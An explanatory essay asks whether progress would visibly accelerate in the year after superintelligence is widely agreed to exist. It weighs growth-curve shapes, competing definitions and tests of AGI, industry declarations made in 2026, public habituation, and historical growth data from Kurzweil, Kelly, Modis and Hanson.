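# The year after agreed superintelligence: would progress visibly accelerate?

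## What is the disagreement about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose most informed people come to agree that such a system exists. The disagreement is about how much the world would change over the following year. The year might bring advances that used to take decades, including cures, new materials and AI systems far more capable than the one people had agreed about. Or it might feel much like the previous few years, which had also been full of remarkable news, and someone looking back could struggle to say when anything changed.

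People use the other terms in this debate loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the range of intellectual work, but definitions vary. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI at OpenAI originally meant a system able to do any economically valuable task at human level or better. That included physical tasks, which most people now leave out. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), uses "superintelligence" both for a system that can do all AI research unaided and for one that can do every digital task. A system could do all AI research and still be little help in designing a clinical trial, so it matters which meaning people have in mind when they agree that a system is superintelligent.

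Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This loop might cause an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability, or it might cause a much smaller rise. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts even loops whose gains quickly fizzle out as recursive self-improvement.

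Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives Bostrom's three speeds: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Much of that transition will already have happened by the time people agree that superintelligence exists. The open questions are whether AI will keep improving after that and how much of the rest of the world will change with it.

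In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Futurists use the word for the period when machine intelligence makes progress too fast for older models of the future to hold. Most people who expect a singularity in the futurists' sense don't expect anything to become infinite.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.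 Good thought it would probably arrive before the year 2000. The argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve, since it works equally well whether each new design takes a day or a decade.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) brought speed into the debate with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded". He argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Vinge asked what would happen a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two, but could offer only an analogy to the rise of humankind. His timing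 was also vague. The essay expects developments once thought a million years away to happen in "the next century", which could easily include a first year with little visible acceleration.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) adopted Vinge's term "Singularity" and applied it to a curve of technological growth. He argued that technology speeds up its own development, so its growth is at least exponential, and that at some point this century it will become too fast for unaided humans to follow. The change will look like a rupture to them, but mathematically, he wrote, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite throughout. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts of an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and of the Singularity by 2045, a gap of sixteen years, whereas Vinge was wondering about days and months.

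People often combine these views, but they shouldn't, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A forecast for 2099 that extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Good's view, in which machine researchers would push progress off that trend. It also contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view, that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do.

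### Four shapes on a graph

Much of the quarrel comes down to the shape of a line. Take an imaginary capability index, a single score that combines many tests of AI. It stood at 100 a year before the agreed date and stands at 200 on the date itself. Here are four ways it could go on:

| Shape | Year before | Agreed date | Year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
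| Acceleration | 100 | 200 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Jump | 100 | 200 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Growth towards a vertical line | 100 | 200 | no finite value | – |

In the steady exponential, the index doubles every year. Starting from 100, it gains 100 points, then 200, then 400, so anyone who counts points will feel that progress is speeding up although the percentage rate never changes. Under acceleration, or super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so the index doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third. In the jump, the index doubles three times in one year and then returns to its old pace, which leaves it permanently two years ahead of schedule.

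Growth towards a vertical line needs the doubling times to shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite stretch of time. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do the work of making computers faster, and run on those same computers. Every doubling of computer speed then halves the wait for the next doubling. If the waits are two years, one year, six months and so on, they add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside. (In the table the first wait is one year, so the line turns vertical one year after the agreed date.)

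A rising growth rate is not enough to reach infinity by a finite date. Ord points out that a score that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after eventually grows faster than any exponential, yet still has a finite value on every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Something would intervene first, such as a minimum time for one AI system to produce its successor. Forecasts of a vertical line are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

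On an ordinary scale, steady exponential growth always looks as if it has just begun to take off, wherever the graph ends. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion. It gives equal height to equal multiplication, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400, and a score that doubles every year forms a straight line. If the growth rate rises, the line bends upward. A jump appears as one steep stretch between two gentler, parallel ones. Growth that would reach infinity by a finite date still approaches a vertical line on this scale, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

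In technical terms, then, the question is whether the line on the logarithmic graph keeps its slope, but the answer can depend on which measure is plotted. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are already logarithmic. A chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nothing about chess determines which description is right. AI benchmarks have the same problem, so the claim that progress is not accelerating means little without a stated scale.

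### The case for a break and the case for more of the same

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, argued against Karpathy that there would be a break in the growth trend. In his view, earlier technologies made workers more productive, but an AI that can replace a person at a computer is itself labour. Billions of copies would be like billions of extra people who invent things, start companies and find their own place in the economy, much as skilled immigrants do. Patel also argued that growth rates have changed before. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% a year to 2%, and places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen have sustained more than 10% for decades. He could imagine 20%, which would take an economy of 100 to 120 in a year, rather than the 102 that 2% growth would give.

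A year later, Patel had moved further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, told an audience of economists and bankers to expect science as a whole to speed up. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and so has a stake in the matter. For science outside AI, he offered "evocative examples", such as mathematical solutions and drug candidates, rather than a measured rate of progress.

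Karpathy replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades and looks like the progress we already see. Compilers, search engines and code editors, for example, all helped engineers build the next round of tools. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, and found only "the same exponential". He argued that new technology spreads so slowly that its effects average out, and that AI will keep growth at 2%, just as the internet did.

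Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed up progress less than the last. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith wonders whether anyone could tell an explosion from what is already happening. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, yet people don't call that an explosion.

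Mowshowitz objected, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that Karpathy was partly denying the premise. That seems right, because Karpathy predicted an AI that would do some things and fail at others, which is not a superintelligence. This part of the case for continuity no longer applies once everyone grants that the system outperforms the best humans at nearly everything. The part about slow diffusion still applies, though, because the system would still have to spread from data centres to hospitals and building sites.

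The Industrial Revolution, Patel's best precedent, is also weaker evidence about a single year than it may seem, because growth took generations to accelerate. Patel acknowledged that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found no single key invention. So one can believe that growth will eventually rise tenfold and also that the first twelve months will look fairly ordinary. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes of this kind depend more on beliefs about history than on facts about AI. The exchange over growth supports their view, since Patel and Karpathy spent much of it on steam-age growth rates and the iPhone.

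Many people find a middle position more natural, in which AI capability rises sharply without a similar rise in economic output. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software improvements have the shortest delays, because each round requires only training a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. If better software is enough to sustain an intelligence explosion, AI could improve enormously within the year while the world's stock of machinery barely changed.

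Conversely, perfectly smooth progress in AI could cause sudden bursts of productivity growth in one industry after another. Smith notes that businesses tend to adopt a technology once it crosses some threshold of usefulness. Productivity in that line of work then rises very fast for a short while, as it did with electrification.

### Visible to whom?

Benchmarks would probably show a change first, though fewer people would see it there than anywhere else. Researchers who follow an index such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could see the trend bend upward within months, but such a bend could also mean little. Ord gives the example of a system whose accuracy on some set of tasks climbs to 100%. Its average time between failures then goes to infinity, so a graph of that measure shows a vertical line, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

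Discoveries, at least famous ones, reach a wider audience. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in what Patel reports as 88 hours. Mathematicians could hardly miss it. Output statistics show such progress much less clearly, because they appear months late and combine AI with rents, haircuts and everything else people pay for. Even the best year in the history of mathematics could therefore have no visible effect on GDP.

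Acceleration is even harder to judge from daily life, because what people notice depends on how large a thing has become as well as how fast it grows. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 connected computers to 80,000 over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the effect was obvious, though the growth rate was the same. Someone who lived through both periods could easily have thought that growth had suddenly sped up, and could also have missed a real speedup in the 1980s.

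## Would people agree on a date, and would they notice a change?

The year starts on the day when most informed people accept that superintelligence exists. There is no agreed way to fix that day. How the day is chosen matters because some definitions of superintelligence already include the acceleration in progress that people want to ask about.

### What would count

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a definition of this kind in an interview at the end of 2024, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024). He said that if science worldwide sped up threefold or even tenfold, so that each year brought the discoveries people used to expect from ten years, it "would feel like superintelligence had arrived".

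On this test progress has to accelerate before anyone can declare superintelligence. It makes little sense to ask afterwards whether superintelligence speeds up progress, since a system that didn't would never have qualified. Oddly, though, the following year need not be any faster. Say science produces one unit of discovery a year, then ten units in the year that convinces everybody, then ten again. The year after agreement would be astonishing by the old standard and no quicker than the year before it. (Altman also talked about compounding the gains from year to year. If each year's pace were ten times the last, the second year would bring a hundred units, but the remark is too loose to settle this.)

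The test also needs a measure of how fast science is moving, and there isn't an accepted one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, which is close to the bottom of his range. But a scientist who gets through three times as much work doesn't necessarily make three times as many discoveries.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, instead proposed testing ability by training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing this test would not show how fast the world would change over the following year, because the system might be too expensive to use for much else, or it might transform physics within months.

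Hassabis meant this as a test of AGI, which The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him defining as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test defines superintelligence instead, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Musk has a point, since almost no human would pass.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a much lower standard that he calls "minimal AGI", meaning roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Most people never produce new physics, so a system could meet this standard without doing so. An AI could also conceivably derive general relativity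 while still failing at something an ordinary person finds easy. So even two founders of the same laboratory could see their standards met on different dates, and it isn't clear whose would be met first.

Hector Zenil of King's College London has a stricter definition than any of them. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a superintelligence as flawless at picking out the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. An AI that outperformed every living scientist but made occasional mistakes would not qualify, and by that standard people might never agree that superintelligence had arrived.

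The Einstein test also needs a new model, because today's leading models have read Einstein. Somebody has to train it from scratch on old texts, and keeping later knowledge out is hard. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a model whose developers used only texts from before 1931. Old books can contain newer text, such as a 1960 preface in a 1925 book, and despite a filter the model picked up facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an independent researcher's model trained on texts from before 1900. The researcher gave it some strong hints, including the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is near the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. Such failures are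 weak evidence about the leading models, which learned from far more text. If a 1911 model did produce general relativity, sceptics would reasonably ask whether some of Einstein's work had leaked into its training data.

### The declarations of 2026

In July 2026, without waiting for any of these tests, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now in the singularity" and that no single moment marked the tipping point, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A year earlier, he had written that the takeoff had started but that superintelligence was only close. In his usage, then, the singularity has no specific start date and can be well under way before superintelligence exists.

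In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry depends on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Legg called such claims premature, but he works at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, so he wasn't neutral either. In October Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* adds that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously.

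On 17 October, at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark announced that "the singularity is here". His evidence was that AI systems had started to do frontier research in 2026, but he expected the speedup of science as a whole to come in the next few years. This reverses the order in Altman's 2024 test, because Clark declares a beginning based on what AI can do and then predicts the acceleration. His prediction could still turn out wrong. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has a stake in the matter, and he acknowledged that he is both a narrator of AI's development and one of the people behind it.

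Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was a little more cautious on 22 November. An Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's Claude model, had just released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence no longer holds AI back from far surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are specialist know-how, "plumbing" (connecting AI to the systems people work with) and experimentation.

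Wang leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence as head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, and joined the company in 2025 after it invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, which he founded, according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop.

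Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, went further on the same day. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. That week the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, in a reaction Common Dreams collected along with Fithian's. Within a few days, with the same proof in the news, well-informed people said that superintelligence was here, that it was on its way and that it wasn't coming.

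Almost everyone who announced the arrival of superintelligence stood to gain from it. That is a good reason to discount their announcements, but not to ignore them, because these people have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used.

Meanwhile the word "superintelligence" became less reliable. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The new term covers exactly what the old one did. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the law counts as AI any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That would include a service that recommends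 films.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a leading model at or near the high bar of superintelligence. Under the federal usage, superintelligence has existed for decades. A poll asking Americans today whether superintelligence exists would partly measure who follows the government's vocabulary.

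### Why agreement would probably come late

Even if people used the same definitions, they would have trouble agreeing on a date, because AI does not overtake humans at everything at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, found that general-purpose systems could solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still made basic errors in projects with many steps. The word "nearly" in the definition of superintelligence allows for such gaps, but people could disagree for a long time about what counts as "nearly".

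Suppose there are 100 kinds of intellectual work, and AI overtakes the best humans at one more each month. Someone who would call it superintelligence at 60 kinds and someone who would wait for 95 would disagree for almost three years, even though they agree on all the facts. At five kinds a month, they would disagree for only seven months. The disagreement would tend to be shorter in an intelligence explosion than if progress were slow and patchy.

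Tests don't settle the matter either, because people stop treating them as decisive once a machine passes. *El test de Einstein* (2026), an opinion column in El País, jokes about feeling sorry for the robots because chess stopped counting as a mark of intelligence when they won at it, then Go, then poker, then Turing's test of whether a machine can talk like a person, and now they must rediscover relativity. The complaint is partly fair, but people also had good reason to look for a better test. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could do little besides play chess, so people learned from its victory that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed.

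Some recent tests also make early failure almost certain. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, threw out every question that the AI models of the time could answer, which helps explain why the best model scored only 8.3% at the launch in January 2025. By February 2026 the record was 48.4%, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields. In Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), experts said this did not amount to AGI.

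GPT-6 Astra did better still on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. More usefully, the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage named ten tasks in advance and said that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Such commitments would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the result later.

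Outsiders also have to judge by the models they can use. In September, people were arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. According to AGI Society, OpenAI already had a more capable internal model by then, and that model had produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Public agreement falls further behind the longer a company keeps its best model private.

Delay can change the answer to the main question, and even reverse it. Suppose an index of AI capability doubles every year until a system crosses the threshold, quadruples in the next year, and then goes back to doubling:

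| | Year before threshold | First year after threshold | Second year after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the index | ×2 | ×4 | ×2 |

If people agree on the day the system crosses the threshold, the following year looks like a sharp break. If they take a year to agree, progress is slower in the twelve months after agreement than in the twelve months before, and a historian who counts from the agreement will find that progress slowed after superintelligence. Anyone who accepts a date that is too early, such as Musk's, might see an uneventful year and conclude that superintelligence made no difference, when it hadn't arrived yet.

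The delay could be short. A mathematical proof that a computer can check leaves much less room for argument than an exam score, and Wang and Musk both posted within days of the Riemann proof. But Wang took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, while Musk said it had arrived. One spectacular result evidently isn't enough to settle the date, even among people inclined to believe.

### Getting used to it

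Even if people agree promptly and progress does speed up, they might not feel it. Altman wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." Table stakes are the minimum anyone expects. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon want to know when it will write a beautiful novel. They marvel at a correct diagnosis and then ask about the cure. Altman expected living through this to feel "impressive but manageable". He described progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

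The mechanism is plausible. If people form their expectations from the recent past, a year in which AI improves as much as they expected won't surprise them, however large the improvement. A rise in the growth rate would surprise them only until they came to expect that too. But an argument about how progress feels can't show that it is smooth, and Altman himself predicted that progress would keep accelerating. He also runs a company that benefits if superintelligence doesn't alarm the public, and he supports his claim mostly by asking readers to remember how strange the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

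The essay is also hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier test, under which a decade's worth of discoveries every year would *feel* like superintelligence. If people get used to wonders as quickly as he says, some could live through such a year without feeling that superintelligence had arrived.

Surveys give only indirect evidence on this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. This doesn't show that they perceived an acceleration, because someone can think a steady pace is too fast.

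Survey answers about daily life suggest that many people have felt little effect from AI so far. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 18% of American adults thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. But chatbot use is growing quickly, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half of adults still didn't use chatbots, so they had had little chance to get used to them.

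The best hint that people get used to AI progress comes from a question that Pew has repeated since 2021. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% five years earlier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Their concern then changed much less, even though AI improved enormously. They may have got used to it, or they may have made up their minds early and stopped paying attention. Neither explanation fits adults under 30, whose concern was still rising in 2026.

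All of these polls came before the Riemann proof, and none of these questions asked people to compare one year with the last. To detect acceleration, a pollster would have to ask the same people every year whether AI had changed their lives more in the past twelve months than in the twelve before.

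## Is each decade already more different than the last?

People might miss an acceleration because they get used to wonders so quickly. It is also possible that there would be no acceleration to miss. Altman ends *The Gentle Singularity* by placing the singularity on an exponential curve that people are already climbing. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology has long grown exponentially, so each decade has brought more change than the decade before.
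2. From any point on an exponential curve, the future looks vertical and the past looks flat.
3. The years after superintelligence look like a wall from here, but people in 1990 could have seen a wall in front of them too, and they got through the following decades without a rupture.
4. Superintelligence is one more point on the curve, so the year after it will be remarkable in much the same way as the years before it.

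The shape of an exponential is a mathematical fact, but whether technology has followed one is a historical question, and the answer depends on what you measure. The weakest assumption is that superintelligence would be just another point on the curve. Exponential growth lasts only as long as the process that produces it, and a superintelligence would change how people produce technology.

Altman doesn't stick to the argument. In the same essay he writes that if AI can do a decade's research in a year, or a month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". He uses the same phrase about robots, which could build more robots, chip factories and data centres once the first million humanoids can dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories. He imagines solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. So his smooth curve can't mean a steady pace.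 Of the four shapes described earlier, he seems to expect acceleration without a jump, and to think that people will cope with it.

Altman had made a calmer prediction in December 2024. "AGI can get built, the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way," he said at the DealBook Summit, as Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. He expected faster growth, but thought society's inertia might keep much from changing in the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes". This prediction was about AGI, and he expected "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. Heath also noticed that OpenAI's leaders seemed to be using "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. A low bar for AGI suited the company because declaring AGI would offer it a way out of its profit-sharing deal with Microsoft.

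### Altman's view in 2026

Altman has since come to expect AI to progress faster and the economy to respond more slowly. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi to expect "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful. His reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, was that the models OpenAI used internally were already speeding up its development work.

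By August Altman was admitting the opposite mistake about everything outside the laboratory. He had thought that the software business would open up to newcomers soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it didn't. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes his explanation that "the economy just has so much inertia". People kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Calcalist's *Sam Altman admits he underestimated how slowly the economy would embrace AI* points out that he said this after a quarter of fairly modest revenue growth at OpenAI, so he had a commercial reason to blame other people's habits, though his explanation may still be right.

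In December he said that progress had accelerated sharply during 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). This might mean that the growth rate is rising, or only that each year's step is bigger than the last, which happens with any exponential even at a constant growth rate.

A remark from a podcast interview on 6 December is harder to reconcile with the historical trend. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* reports that Altman thought AI-assisted research could fit 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress into one year, with teams of up to 10,000 AI agents working on hard problems in parallel. Even if the pace of science doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 100 times today's pace and ten years to reach 1,000 times. A year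 like the one Altman describes would therefore be a break with history if it came soon.

Altman presented it as a possibility and named two limits, computing power and institutions that can't absorb advances as fast as machines produce them. A drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that a week earlier he had called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which suggests he wasn't sure that progress would stay gradual.

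### An exponential curve has no knee

Take anything that starts at 100 and grows by a constant 2% a year:

| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the end | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| Gain during the decade | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Percentage gain | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Every decade adds more than the last, although nothing has accelerated. So someone who feels that each decade differs more than the one before can be right without having evidence of acceleration.

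The faster something grows, the steeper its future looks compared with its past. If an index doubles every year and now stands at 800, it gained 700 over the past three years and will gain 5,600, eight times as much, over the next three. The ratio was the same when the index stood at 100 and will be the same when it reaches 6,400. At 2% annual growth, something that now stands at 100 gained 45 over the past thirty years and will gain 81 over the next thirty, less than twice as much. Altman's picture of a curve that is vertical ahead and flat behind fits computer chips much better than incomes.

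An exponential curve has no "knee", the place where people often say it turns from flat to steep, because it seems to take off wherever the graph ends. The blog post *singularity is near* (amitp, 2005) quotes a comment by the investor Steve Jurvetson that if you plot the curve again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years too.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly used this to argue against the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He reasoned that if steepness is the only sign of a singularity, then one has always been near and always will be.

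Kelly also thinks that people inside a great transition can't perceive it. He imagines a caveman trying to persuade others around a fire that they have begun to talk, while they only want to know if he has finished with a bone. If Kelly is right, the year after superintelligence could feel ordinary even if historians later date a new era from it.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted the mathematics but argued that some points on a smooth curve matter more than others. He said growth has explosive effects once a technology is large enough to transform the world, and gave the internet as an example.

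Kurzweil has the stronger argument here, at least about AI. An AI that improves by the same percentage every year will go from slightly worse than the best AI researchers to slightly better in one ordinary step. After that, research no longer has to wait for people. Kelly has since accepted a similar point. When a reader of a later version of his essay objected that a system can reorganise itself suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, Kelly agreed and said such a transition could come "any day now".

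### Has progress followed one curve?

Kurzweil rests his law of accelerating returns partly on a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. The chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones get shorter. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended that line to the present and found that the Singularity should already be imminent, forty years ahead of Kurzweil's schedule. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic isn't valid.

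He was right about that, but the reason also weakens the chart. Its time axis runs backwards from the present. If each gap is half as long as the time remaining until today, the milestones fall a million years ago, 500,000 years ago, 250,000 years ago and so on, with infinitely many just before today. Kelly argued that someone who drew the same graph in 1800 would have seen them cluster just before 1800. The two graphs can't both be right about the same events. A likely explanation is that people list recent events in more detail than old ones.

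Kurzweil tried to rule out bias in his own choices by pooling fifteen lists from different sources. This was a reasonable precaution, but the people who made those lists lived at about the same time, so they would all have been inclined to give recent events too much weight.

His law also makes a claim that is easier to check. As Bess describes it in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, all the technological achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the rate of progress of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected another twenty years' worth of progress at that rate in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same again in the seven years after that. The years from 2000 to 2014 should therefore have brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century. The number of transistors on a chip did grow by much more in those years than in the whole of the previous century. But the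 twentieth century also brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and electric light in most homes of the rich world, and it is hard to name inventions from those fourteen years that match them. For technology in general, the law's first testable prediction seems to have failed.

(The shrinking intervals look more dramatic than they are. If they kept halving, from fourteen years to seven and then to three and a half, they would run out in 2028. But if the pace of progress simply doubles every decade, the waits for each further twenty years' worth are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Those waits get shorter for ever without adding up to a finite total, and the underlying growth rate is a constant 7% a year.)

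The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book, drew a different conclusion from that data. Modis thinks anything subject to competition eventually runs into limits and follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies do this, but argues that a new one takes over as each old one flattens, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Modis thinks the total also follows one large S-curve and is now in the middle of it.

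The two shapes are nearly identical early on, so it is easy to predict a plateau too soon. Fisher and Severini recount that Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected it to stop at about 72% of people. In the United States it has passed 90% and is still rising. Modis presented the forecast as notional, and its error doesn't refute S-curves in general, since internet use can't exceed 100% of people. But it does show how hard it is to predict a curve's ceiling from its early part.

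Economists have reached further back with figures for population and output. In the economist Robin Hanson's account, which Pueyo summarises in *The Dawn of Magic*, human history consists of several long stretches of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before:

| Way of life | Doubling time | Growth in a typical decade |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.003% |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.7% |
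| Industry | 20 years | 41% |

The figures for foragers and farmers measure population, and the last figure measures the size of the economy. They are rough, but the differences are so large that even big errors wouldn't matter much. For almost all of human history, one decade was practically indistinguishable from the next. Each decade has visibly outdone the last only in the industrial period, which is about two centuries long.

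Hanson's account also undermines the idea of a single smooth curve, because in it the growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 50-fold with industry. Any historian would call a third such change a sharp break, but it might not be visible within a year. The earlier transitions were quick only compared with the doubling time of the period that was ending, and by that measure a transition today could take up to two decades.

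Pueyo extends the series in both directions, from DNA that doubled in length every 400 million years to AI whose price for a given task halves every 100 days. The longer series is less convincing because what it measures keeps changing, from strands of DNA to brains, people, output, transistors and finally prices. You can always find acceleration if you can pick the fastest-growing thing in each era. Bacteria, for example, can double in half an hour, and presumably could long before brains existed.

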